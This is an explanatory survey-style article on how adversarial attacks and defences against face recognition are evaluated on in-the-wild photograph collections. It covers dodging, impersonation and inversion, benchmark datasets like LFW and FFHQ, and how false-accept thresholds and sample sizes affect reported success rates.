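# Evaluating adversarial attacks and defences on in-the-wild face photographs

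## How face recognition works and what attacks and defences change

Face recognition software identifies a person from an image of their face. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and websites use it to find other pictures of a stranger. Deep neural networks took over the field after 2014, when DeepFace first approached human accuracy on photographs from the web, according to Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra's *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a faint pattern of noise, invisible to people, could make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Face recognition software turned out to have the same weakness.

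An attack on face recognition either alters a photograph so that software misidentifies the person in it, or rebuilds a face from data the software holds. A defence tries to prevent, detect or undo the attack. Researchers mostly test both on in-the-wild photographs, meaning pictures taken without controlling the pose, lighting, expression or camera. These pictures usually come from the web. Most tests compare two faces and produce a score.

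### From photograph to decision

da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critique of the technology, counts how much of an image survives each stage of a typical system. The input is a camera frame of about 2 million pixel values. A detector, itself a neural network, finds the face and marks five landmarks on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the two corners of the mouth. The software then computes the rotation, scaling and shift that bring those five points as close as possible to five fixed positions, and redraws the image accordingly, so that the eyes land in the same place in every picture. It keeps a square of 112 by 112 pixels, 12,544 in all, and discards the rest.

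These steps make up the front end, which can strongly affect accuracy. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of the recogniser FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that skipping alignment can also distort measurements of how well an attack works.

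The recogniser takes the crop and returns an embedding, which in da Hora's example is a list of 512 numbers. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known way to train one. During training, the network sorts millions of photographs by person. Each person in the training set has a direction in the 512-dimensional space. The network scores better when the angle θ between a photograph's embedding and the right person's direction is smaller. ArcFace makes the task harder by replacing cos θ with cos(θ + 0.5) for the right person, as if the angle were half a radian wider. To score well, the network has to place embeddings of the same person close together and leave gaps between people. After training, the engineers discard the list of known people and keep only the part that computes embeddings, which also works on people outside the training set.

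To compare two photographs, the system computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity between two photographs' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity exceeds the match threshold, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person.

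Face recognition systems have no single correct threshold for declaring a match. *City Sentinel* (2026) describes a surveillance system that declares a match above 0.35, while the system in *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which finds missing people in crowds, uses 0.72. Both embed faces with ArcFace networks and compare the embeddings by cosine similarity, so a pair of photographs scoring 0.5 would match only in the first system. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards institute NIST, Grother (2026) describes the threshold as a policy choice made by the system's owner. Commercial products also score on different scales. For two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, one recent algorithm returned 6803.72 and another 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach those scores. A 2014 algorithm returned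 2521, which 48% of such pairs would reach.

That share is the false-accept rate (FAR), also called the false match rate. Raising the threshold lowers the FAR but rejects more genuine pairs. The field's international vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), uses "false match" for single comparisons and "false accept" for whole transactions, but research on attacks seldom makes this distinction. According to the same standard, confirming a match shows that a score met a threshold, but does not establish the truth.

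### One comparison or a search

Verification is a one-to-one comparison, such as checking a traveller's live face against their passport photograph. Identification searches a gallery by comparing one face with every entry and, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes, ranking the entries by cosine similarity.

Errors accumulate in a search because every entry is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate for a single comparison is FMR and the gallery holds *N* other people, a formula from NIST (2022) gives, in its simplest form, the probability of at least one false match:

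$$1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^{N}$$

At a false accept rate (FAR) of one in a million, about 1% of searches against a gallery of 10,000 entries return a false match. With 12 million entries, the gallery size in Grother's demonstrations, nearly all searches do. At an FAR of 1%, the setting Parlayıcı and colleagues use to test privacy tools, a search against only 500 entries returns a false match 99% of the time. The formula behind these figures treats comparisons as independent, and NIST notes that some search algorithms do not follow it.

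Grother distinguishes two ways that system owners run searches. In unattended identification, the system reports only candidates above a strict threshold. In an investigation, it removes the threshold and gives a person the top few candidates, however weak, so even a search for someone absent from the gallery returns a face. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) uses this deliberately, taking the most similar wrong person from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 images to build police lineups. The difference matters a lot to someone trying to stay hidden, because a photograph can fall below the threshold in a one-to-one test and still put its subject at the top of an investigator's list.

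### Attacks that alter a photograph

Dodging means altering a photograph so that it no longer matches its subject, by lowering its similarity score with an earlier photograph of them. Impersonation means altering it to match a chosen other person, by raising its similarity score with a photograph of that person.

Writers differ on what counts as dodging. Vakhshiteh and colleagues require the system to mistake the face for another person's, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, describe the system recognising nobody. Most tests on photographs use a weaker criterion than either, requiring only that the similarity to the subject's own photograph fall below the threshold, whatever else the image matches. Kilany and Mahfouz call the same thing obfuscation.

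Parlayıcı and colleagues, citing experiments by Zhou and colleagues, point out that a successful impersonation is not always a successful dodge. One image can be similar enough to two people to match both. Passport fraudsters rely on this when they blend two faces into one picture, called a morph, so that an accomplice's passport also works for someone else.

If an attacker could change a photograph without limit, the task would be trivial, since a picture of a different person dodges perfectly. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write it as

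$$\|x_{\mathrm{adv}}-x\|_p<\varepsilon$$

where *x* is the original image, *x*<sub>adv</sub> the altered one and *p* the way of measuring size. The commonest choice limits the largest change to any pixel value. With a budget of 16 out of 255, a value of 100 may end up anywhere between 84 and 116, and every pixel in the picture may use the full allowance. The basic method, the fast gradient sign method, computes for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker helps the attack, then moves all of them by the permitted amount in the helpful direction. Later versions take many small steps; Parlayıcı and colleagues use 50. Other attacks carry the change in make-up, a patch or a colour shift and keep to no such pixel limit, so their makers have to show in some other way that the picture still looks natural.

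How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recogniser's parameters and can compute the helpful direction exactly. Black-box attackers, who lack the parameters, can send images to the target and learn from its outputs, which Cao and colleagues estimate usually takes between 10,000 and a million queries. Others prepare the image without querying the target, using a surrogate model they can inspect, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Parlayıcı and colleagues test transfer among four recognisers by optimising each image on three and scoring it on the fourth, with each recogniser serving as the target in turn. Kilany and Mahfouz add a "semi-white-box" case, in which the attacker needs full access only once, to train a generator that then produces attacks without it.

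To fool a full system, an attack must also get past more than the recogniser. Cao and colleagues describe commercial pipelines that check first whether the face is live, then whether the image is good enough, and then compare identities. Their attack, which shines coloured light on a printed portrait, passed all three stages 88% of the time. It is a physical attack because it changes the scene before the camera records it, whereas attacks on existing photographs are digital and change the pixels.

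### Attacks that rebuild a face

Many systems store embeddings instead of photographs, partly to protect privacy. A stored embedding is called a template, and template inversion reconstructs a face from it. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *GMoE-FTI*. The attacker runs many face images of their own through a recogniser, records the template for each, and trains a network to turn templates into images, often with a ready-made face generator as its last stage. The trained network can then reconstruct a face from a leaked template. *LBFTI* (2026) requires, among other things, that this face pass the system's match threshold and keep the features by which people judge identity, such as the eye contour and the shape of the nose. Some attacks don't need a template. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025)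 reconstructs each face from 20,000 similarity scores.

Model inversion uses a trained model to try to reconstruct the faces of people whose photographs were in its training set. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) traces the method to work by Fredrikson, whose attack used the model's gradients. Weaker attackers, who see only the model's outputs, compensate with face generators and public data. Template inversion can affect anyone enrolled in the system, even if their photographs were never in a training set.

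### Defences, and whose defences they are

Defences for a face recogniser include adversarial training, detection and purification. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Kilany and Mahfouz call it the most popular approach, but it slows training, and a model that withstands the attacks it was trained on may still fail against others. Detection leaves the recogniser unchanged and trains a separate classifier to tell attacked images from clean ones. Purification cleans the image before it reaches the recogniser. Cleaning every image can damage unattacked photographs and cause false rejections, so Kilany and Mahfouz reserve the term "purification" for methods that clean only suspicious images, though most writers use it more loosely.

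Template protection transforms or encrypts stored embeddings so that a thief cannot read them directly. However, *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) recovers templates from the system's yes-or-no results, then rebuilds faces from them.

People in photographs can also defend themselves with a protective perturbation, a small change they make to their own picture before posting it so that friends still recognise them but software does not. The tools Fawkes and LowKey introduced the idea. *AuraMask* (2026) creates changes that look like an attractive photo filter and target the embedding step. It is designed for systems that compare one altered photograph with one unaltered one. Anonymisation goes further and removes the identity from an image, usually without trying to keep the person recognisable to anyone. *Development of a defacing algorithm*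 (2025) does this to medical head scans, which contain enough of the face for a recogniser to work on, and measures the result by the distance between face embeddings.

A protective perturbation and a dodging attack are technically the same thing. If one pushes 90 out of 100 photographs below the match threshold, a privacy researcher reports 90% protection and a security researcher reports a 90% attack success rate. Purification can likewise protect the operator from a criminal in disguise or strip the protection from a private citizen's holiday pictures. Some scoring rules make sense only for privacy or only for security. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a photograph as protected if the detector finds no face in it, which is reasonable for someone avoiding a search engine. At a locked door, the same failure keeps the person out, so a security test could hardly count it as a successful attack.

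### Numbers and pictures

Quantitative evidence is a score computed by a fixed rule over many images, while qualitative evidence is the images themselves or what observers think of them. Papers on inversion typically offer both. Shen and colleagues print original faces beside their reconstructions and also report, for seven types of recogniser not used in training, an average gain of 40% in the rate at which systems accept the reconstructions as the right person. Readers can see in the pictures that a nose is wrong or an age is off, but somebody chose which pictures to show. The acceptance rate covers the whole test set but measures only how recognisers respond. Observers' opinions are still judgements when a researcher counts them, and they can disagree with the machine measurements. The industry professionals whom Cao and colleagues surveyed rated cheap, visible attacks as more dangerous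 than the imperceptible ones that researchers value.

Scores for reconstruction attacks measure different things. *SoK* (2025), which benchmarks these attacks, separates measures that compare two images, such as the structural similarity index (SSIM) and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images and so can't show whether any particular face is correct. Evaluations of model inversion usually use a separate classifier, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that changing the classifier changes the result for the same images.

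| Claim | Two things compared | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph no longer matches its subject (dodging, protective perturbation, anonymisation) | Altered photograph and a photograph of the same person | Share of images below the match threshold |
| The photograph matches someone else (impersonation) | Altered photograph and a photograph of the target | Share of images above the match threshold |
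| A template reveals a face (template inversion) | Reconstructed face and the stored template, or another photograph of the person | Share of reconstructions above the match threshold |
| A model reveals its training faces (model inversion) | Reconstructed face and the identity the attacker aimed at | Share that a separate classifier assigns to that identity |
| The change is hard to see | Altered photograph and its original | SSIM, PSNR or observers' ratings |
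| The images look realistic | Set of produced images and set of real photographs | FID or observers' ratings |
| A defence works | Attack results with and without the defence | Fall in attack success, alongside errors on clean photographs |

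## The photograph collections used for testing and what they can show

Researchers usually test attacks and defences on samples from public photograph collections rather than taking new photographs. Many papers use the same few collections. Vakhshiteh and colleagues listed LFW, CASIA-WebFace, MegaFace, VGGFace2 and CelebA as the most common in attack studies. Newer papers often use CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, whose larger pictures suit modern image generators.

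The phrase "in the wild" became popular with Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. For many earlier collections, small teams photographed people in one place over a short time, which let the teams control pose and lighting. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, the paper that introduced LFW, compares it with several of these, including FERET (14,126 images of 1,199 people) and BioID (1,521 images of 23 people). The LFW team used news photographs instead, so nobody had posed or lit the subjects for research. The pictures still aren't a fair sample of all photographs, because the team kept only faces that an automatic detector of the time could find, which favours people looking roughly towards the camera.

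| Collection | Source | Size | Identity labels | Resolution and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | News photographs on the web | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | Yes, names | 250 × 250 pixels, face with surroundings |
| CelebA | Celebrity photographs on the web | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | Yes | Mixed sizes; the usual aligned version is 178 × 218 |
| CelebA-HQ | A selection from CelebA | 30,000 images | Yes, through CelebA | 1024 × 1024, aligned, whole head |
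| VGGFace2 | Google Image Search | 3.3 million images of about 9,100 people | Yes | Mixed sizes, loose crop around the face |
| FFHQ | Flickr | 70,000 images | None | 1024 × 1024, aligned, whole head |

For LFW, software enlarged the face detector's box 2.2 times in each dimension, according to University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)*. The original box therefore spans about 114 of the picture's 250 pixels in width and height, and the rest is hair, shoulders and background. CelebA-HQ is the least in-the-wild of the five collections. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA ran neural networks over CelebA pictures to remove compression marks and add detail, then kept the 30,000 that scored best on an automatic quality measure.

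### Why FFHQ has no second photograph

FFHQ has no identity labels to record which photographs show the same person. It may well contain two pictures of one woman taken years apart, but the files don't identify them as a pair. In a dodging test on FFHQ, the only photograph known to show the same person as the altered one is therefore its original.

*AuraMask* also compares each altered photograph with its original, using another set of Flickr faces. It calls this the worst case for someone trying to hide, because the unaltered photograph would match itself perfectly. Most searches compare a photograph with others taken on different days, where the similarity is well below 1 even before any alteration. A test against the original can't show how often an altered photograph would match those others. Testing that requires at least two photographs of each person, which LFW has for only 1,680 of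 its 5,749 people.

Researchers could use a recogniser to group FFHQ pictures by person, but the labels would then contain that recogniser's mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DiffMI*, a template inversion attack, leave FFHQ out because they need to compare each reconstruction with other photographs of the same person. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, an impersonation attack, describe the 1,000 FFHQ faces they use as "distinct identities", but FFHQ has no labels to confirm this. The missing labels matter less for impersonation, since two random pictures seldom show the same person. Setting a threshold needs more care, because it depends on the highest similarity scores between different people, and an unnoticed pair of the same person would be among them. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore repeated their FFHQ calibration on CelebA-HQ, with one photograph per labelled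 person.

### How a large collection shrinks

In DiffAttack, Ahmadieh and Karimian follow a common protocol. They take 1,000 source photographs from each of CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, split each set into five groups of 200, and pair each source with a target face. The FFHQ sample is 1.4% of that collection. Wang and colleagues cut both LFW and CelebA-HQ to 100 people with ten photographs each. Only 158 people in LFW have ten or more photographs, so the LFW sample is made up of people who were often in the news. Parlayıcı and colleagues use 142 people from CelebA-HQ to test dodging against other photographs of the same person.

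*AuraMask* narrows its collection the most, from 1.5 million Flickr faces to five. The test portion has 6,530 faces, and the first user study drew on 1,000 of those. Some were blurred, dark or not human, so the researchers picked five clear, well-lit faces for a second study.

The size of the sample limits how precisely a success rate can be known. If a share *p* of *n* independent trials succeeds, an approximate 95% interval is

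$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the success rate is 90% in one group of 200 photographs, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.2 percentage points either way. With all 1,000 photographs, it is 1.9 points. Testing the same photographs on four recognisers gives 4,000 results, but these are not independent because they come from the same 1,000 photographs.

These margins are often wider than the gaps between competing methods. On CelebA-HQ with FaceNet as the target, the three best methods in DiffAttack's comparison scored 64.14%, 63.50% and 62.63%. Rates near 63% from two separate samples of 1,000 can differ by about 4 points through chance, so the order of those three is weak evidence of which method is better. The figures 64.14% and 62.63% also can't be simple shares of 1,000 photographs, since those would have at most one decimal place. The count may exclude some photographs, or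 the figures may be averages of several runs.

If two methods attack the same photographs, a paired comparison can be more precise because it measures the change on each photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues use this approach, and their interval for one change in an attack's success was 3.4 points wide on 1,000 FFHQ photographs and 8.4 points wide for the same attack on 150 CelebA-HQ photographs.

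### False accepts need far more pairs

Rare errors are harder to measure than common successes. LFW's standard test has 6,000 pairs, of which 3,000 show different people (impostor pairs). Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches none of those 3,000. If its true false-accept rate (FAR) were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>, which falls to 5% when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

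The result is therefore consistent with any FAR up to about one in 1,000. A threshold with an FAR of one in 10,000 would produce an average of 0.3 false accepts among these pairs, so an engineer could not use them to distinguish it from a threshold with an FAR several times as high.

*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) cites two rules of thumb for measuring an FAR. The stricter one requires at least 30 expected false matches, and the looser one requires ten, which leaves an uncertainty of about 62% either way. Measuring an FAR of one in 10,000 would take 300,000 independent pairs under the strict rule and 100,000 under the loose one. LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs give exactly 30 expected false matches at an FAR of 1%, the setting common in attack papers.

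Pairing each of 500 photographs with every other gives 124,750 pairs, but these pairs are not independent observations. Each photograph appears in 499 of them, so one blurred picture, or one face with very ordinary features, can raise hundreds of scores at once. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrate on 124,750 pairs and give their sample size as 500.

Dai and colleagues measured how much such sharing costs. Let *Y<sub>c</sub>* be 1 if comparison *c* gives a false match and 0 otherwise, and let *p* be the true FAR. Over *N* comparisons, the variance of the estimated FAR is

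$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{FAR}})=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{(c,d)\in S}\mathrm{Cov}(Y_c,Y_d)$$

The first term is the variance if the comparisons were independent. The second adds the covariances over *S*, the ordered pairs of different comparisons that share a person. Dividing *p*(1 − *p*) by this variance gives the effective number of independent comparisons. Dai and colleagues estimated this number for IJB-C, a test collection of 3,531 people, by redrawing the people at random 1,000 times. Its official test lists 15.6 million impostor comparisons, but at an FAR of one in a million they were equivalent to only 2.7 million independent ones. The expected number of false matches is then 2.7, which is too few under either rule. Researchers regularly publish IJB-C results at that FAR.

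Attack tests have the same weakness when many pairs share a target. DiffAttack's description could mean one target per group or five, but either way each target recurs in at least 40 pairs. Before any attack, the recogniser MobileFace matched 13.6% of DiffAttack's CelebA-HQ sources to their targets, at a threshold meant to admit 1%. FaceNet matched only 0.8%. A badly set threshold could explain MobileFace's figure, as could one or two targets whose faces resemble many others.

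### When more people make the test easier

Adding people to a test can make an anonymisation method look more effective than it is. Hanisch, Todt and colleagues (2023) argue in *A False Sense of Privacy* that researchers borrowed their tests from face recognition, where a crowd of similar people makes the task harder. That difficulty helps an anonymiser. Suppose a blurred picture still shows that its subject is a bearded man in his sixties. Among 5,000 people, a hundred might fit, and an attacker who has to name one will usually be wrong. Among ten varied people, perhaps only one fits, and the same picture identifies him.

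Hanisch and colleagues therefore recommend small sets of people who are easy to tell apart. They add that small sets are often more realistic, because an attacker may already have used other information, such as a device identifier, to narrow down the candidates.

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit this argument. K-Same, a method that averages each face with similar ones, defeated 42% of one-to-one comparisons but 94% of attempts to pick the person out of a large group. The number of candidates explains only part of the difference, because the one-to-one attacker also had the original photograph.

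The right collection size depends on the attacker. A large collection is realistic for testing the protection of someone who posts a picture anonymously, since an attacker may search millions of faces to identify them. A colleague trying to work out which of eight people is in a blurred picture has a much easier task. Ten people also make a poor statistical sample, though a researcher could draw many small groups from a large collection and average the results.

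### Label errors and saturation

LFW's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, lists six pairs in the standard test that are wrongly labelled "same person". The maintainers ask users to keep these pairs so that new results stay comparable with old ones. Six errors hardly mattered when recognisers got hundreds of pairs wrong. But the public recogniser that Dai and colleagues use as an auditor scores 99.82%, which means about 11 mistakes in 6,000 pairs, and the faulty labels could account for about half of those mistakes.

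LFW is now saturated, meaning that good recognisers score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. According to Dai and colleagues, six training methods differed by only 0.17 percentage points on average across LFW and its harder variants. Saturation can help an attack test, because nearly every failure on an altered photograph must then come from the alteration. But it makes it hard to measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on clean photographs, because a fall from 99.8% to 99.5% on LFW is a difference of 18 pairs.

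Label errors do more damage at strict thresholds, because a few very high impostor scores set the threshold there. MS1MV3, a collection of 93,431 people, contains duplicate images under different names. A recogniser gives two copies of an image a similarity of 1, but the labels count them as an impostor pair. Dai and colleagues found that these duplicates raised the threshold. At an FAR of one in ten million, the recogniser rejected 72% of genuine pairs before they merged the duplicates and 3.6% afterwards.

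### People the recogniser already knows

A fair test uses people who were not in the recogniser's training data. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found that LFW shares many people, and even images, with the popular training set MS1MV2. They trained recognisers on equal-sized parts of MS1MV2, some with people from LFW and some without. The overlap raised measured accuracy, and raised it more on harder tests. Dai and colleagues reported an overlap of 2,009 people and a gain of 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points. The largest gain is several times the 0.17-point spread between the six training methods.

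The distortion is much larger at strict thresholds. Dai and colleagues took a recogniser trained on another collection, WebFace42M, and tested it on MS1MV3 before and after removing the people who seemed to appear in both. At an FAR of one in 10,000, the share of genuine pairs it rejected rose from 0.46% to 1.65%. At one in a million, it rose from 1.38% to 19.14%. Removing the same number of people at random made no such difference. A recogniser learns to separate the faces of the people it is trained on, so including these people in the test removes the highest impostor scores and makes a lower threshold appear safe. The threshold for one in a million was 0.34 with these people included and 0.53 without them.

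Most attack papers use an FAR of 1%, where familiar and unfamiliar people had almost identical impostor scores, so this problem probably doesn't affect their thresholds. At a fixed threshold, though, familiar people's genuine pairs were still easier to match. A celebrity in the recogniser's training data may therefore be harder to hide than a private citizen, and a protection tool tested on celebrities could look weaker than it would be for its users.

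How many people a test collection shares with a training set depends on how the collection was assembled. Dai and colleagues audited five collections of people photographed with and without face masks, looking for people who also appear in WebFace42M. The audit flagged 60% and 49% of the people in the two collections built from lists of Chinese celebrities, but 0.3% or fewer in the three whose makers photographed people themselves. Some flags are wrong. When reviewers looked at 100 flagged people from IJB-C, they could judge only 58, and the estimated share of correct flags was 69%.

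Generators may also have been trained on the test photographs. DiffMI uses a generator trained on CelebA-HQ and rebuilds faces from both CelebA-HQ and LFW. The results of Wang and colleagues show no consistent advantage on CelebA-HQ. With FaceNet as the target, the share of rebuilt faces that matched other photographs of the same person was about 10 percentage points higher on CelebA-HQ than on LFW, but for the other three target recognisers the difference was no more than 3 points.

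### Which groups the photographs show

Celebrities are not representative of the public, and Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues describe LFW as unbalanced in race and gender. Average results on such a collection can hide weak protection for underrepresented groups. The researchers therefore tested seven obfuscation methods on balanced collections. One collection, BFW, has 100 people in each of eight groups defined by race and gender, with 25 photographs of each person.

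Some methods failed before any recogniser was run. Fawkes, the protection tool, produced no output for 16% of the photographs in BFW and 51% of those in DemogPairs, another balanced collection. The researchers attribute this to its face detector, and the failures were often photographs of Asian women and Black men. Leaving such photographs out of the count inflates the success rate. A method that fails on 51% of photographs and hides 90% of the rest hides only 44% of them all.

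Among the photographs that got through, Black men were the least protected under most methods when the attacker used the recogniser ArcFace. With the commercial service Face++, tested on three methods, white people tended to be the least protected. The inequality therefore depends on both the method and the recogniser. *Fairly Private* (2023) also found that common ways of obscuring faces protect groups unequally. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues cite earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues in which minority groups needed larger, and so more visible, perturbations for the same protection.

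A balanced collection can still give misleading results if its photographs are poor. One standard detector found faces in only 28% of BFW's photographs, compared with nearly all of those in the other collections. Small groups can also make results misleading. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues count a gap as bias when one group's success rate falls more than a chosen percentage below another's, and their strictest setting is 2%. At a success rate of 90%, that threshold is 1.8 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 100 people per group.

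Wang and colleagues report that DiffMI lost at most 1.3 points on a "racial minority" subset of LFW and conclude that demographic bias has little effect. The subset had 20 people with ten photographs each. Even 200 independent trials would leave a margin of about 3 points around a 95% success rate, and photographs of the same person are not independent. Combining several minorities could also hide opposite effects in different groups.

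### Consent and withdrawn collections

Few of the people in these collections agreed to appear in them. FFHQ consists of Flickr pictures whose licences allow reuse, but the photographer grants that licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it.

In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of 10 million images of 100,000 people. It took the collection down in 2019, after journalists reported that it included people who had never consented, some of them critics of surveillance. The company said a former employee had run the site. The University of Washington later stopped distributing MegaFace, a collection of Flickr pictures, partly, it said, because of the burden of running it.

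Withdrawing a photograph collection makes older results hard to repeat and doesn't remove existing copies. MS1MV2 and MS1MV3 are cleaned-up versions of the withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, and Dai and colleagues still used MS1MV3 as a test set in 2026. WebFace42M takes part of its list of names from MS-Celeb-1M.

Synthetic faces avoid both the consent problem and the overlap, but they give different test results from real ones. DigiFace-1M contains 99,999 invented people. At an FAR of one in 10,000, Dai and colleagues' recogniser rejected 11.45% of the genuine pairs in DigiFace-1M, against 1.65% for the real people left in MS1MV3 after cleaning. At an FAR of one in a million, it beat a public recogniser by 10 percentage points on the real faces and by 0.4 on the synthetic ones.

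## Attack success rate and the match threshold

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of altered images tested. A dodging success is a similarity below the match threshold with the subject's photograph, and an impersonation success is one above it with the target's. For *N* altered images,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{dodge}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos\left(f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}),f(s_i)\right)<\tau\right]$$

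$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{imp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\cos\left(f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}),f(t_i)\right)>\tau\right]$$

Here *f* is the recogniser, *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>adv</sup> an altered image, *s<sub>i</sub>* a photograph of its subject, *t<sub>i</sub>* a photograph of the target and *τ* the threshold. The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because the inequalities point in opposite directions, raising the threshold can never lower the success rate for dodging or raise it for impersonation.

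Some pairs match without any attack. *Adv-TGD* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), which presents a second impersonation attack, used thresholds meant to accept 1% of strangers. Between 2.1% and 4.9% of its unaltered FFHQ faces already matched the target, depending on the recogniser, and 63.4% to 95.4% matched after the attack. A 5% baseline hardly affects a 95% success rate, but it would account for half of the successes if a weaker attack reached only 10%.

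### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, researchers compare many pairs of different people (impostor pairs) and find the similarity that only a chosen share of them exceed. Parlayıcı and colleagues write this as a quantile of the impostor similarities:

$$\tau=Q_{1-\mathrm{FAR}}(\text{impostor similarities})$$

At a false-accept rate (FAR) of 1%, about 1,247 of the 124,750 impostor pairs score above the threshold. Each recogniser needs its own calibration. On aligned faces, the threshold for an FAR of 1% was 0.179 for IR152 and 0.467 for FaceNet. Many attack papers copy their thresholds from earlier papers instead of calibrating them.

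An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a recogniser's impostor similarities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.07. The thresholds are then

- 0.07 × 2.33 ≈ 0.16 at an FAR of 1%
- 0.07 × 3.09 ≈ 0.22 at an FAR of 0.1%
- 0.07 × 4.75 ≈ 0.33 at an FAR of one in a million.

Suppose an altered photograph scores 0.25 against both a picture of its subject and a picture of the target. At a threshold of 0.16, it matches both people, so it fails to dodge but succeeds at impersonating. At 0.33, the same photograph matches neither, so it succeeds at dodging but fails to impersonate.

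Real thresholds rise in a similar way at first. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) measured them for four public recognisers in *Breaking High Confidence*, a study of impersonation at strict thresholds.

| FAR | Threshold in the invented example | Image scoring 0.25 with both people | Thresholds measured by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 | Impersonates, fails to dodge | 0.14 to 0.19 |
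| 0.1% | 0.22 | Impersonates, fails to dodge | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.26 | Dodges, fails to impersonate | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.30 | Dodges, fails to impersonate | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| 1 in a million | 0.33 | Dodges, fails to impersonate | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Each tenfold cut in the FAR raises the measured thresholds by 0.05 to 0.08, except the last, which raises them by 0.16 to 0.23. Either label errors or real lookalikes could cause this jump. Kim and colleagues repeatedly drew 4,096 people from CASIA-WebFace, with one photograph each. Each draw gives about 8.4 million pairs, and only the eight or so highest scores lie above the one-in-a-million threshold. If 56 of the collection's 10,572 people also appeared under a second name, each draw would contain about eight mislabelled pairs.

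### Thresholds in attack papers and in use

Attack papers commonly use an FAR of 1%, as Ahmadieh and Karimian still did in June 2026. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter 0.1%.

NIST's tests are far stricter. Its one-to-one comparison test includes matching visa photographs with pictures taken at the border. ROC (2025), a US vendor, cites error rates from that test at an FAR of one in a million; an FAR of 1% accepts 10,000 times as many strangers. For a breakdown of errors by age, sex and country of birth, NIST used an FAR of one in 100,000, with a separate threshold for each algorithm. NIST was still adding algorithms to the one-to-one test in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

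The rate in a NIST test may differ from the rate at a real border, because the system's owner chooses the threshold. Amazon's Rekognition service scores pairs of faces from 0 to 100. Its default threshold is 80, but Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. Amazon doesn't publish the formula behind the score, so outsiders can't be certain which cosine similarity corresponds to 99.

A vendor's stated FAR may not hold on other photographs. Parlayıcı and colleagues sent 300 impostor pairs to the commercial service Face++, using the threshold its documentation gives for an FAR of 0.1%. The service matched 1.7% of them, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 3.8%.

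The usual 1% setting puts the match threshold at a low score, which makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. If a protective perturbation keeps 90% of photographs below this threshold, at least 90% will also be below a stricter one, provided that the recogniser and the comparison photographs stay the same. An impersonation rate of 90%, however, may fall when the threshold is stricter.

### The same attack at different thresholds

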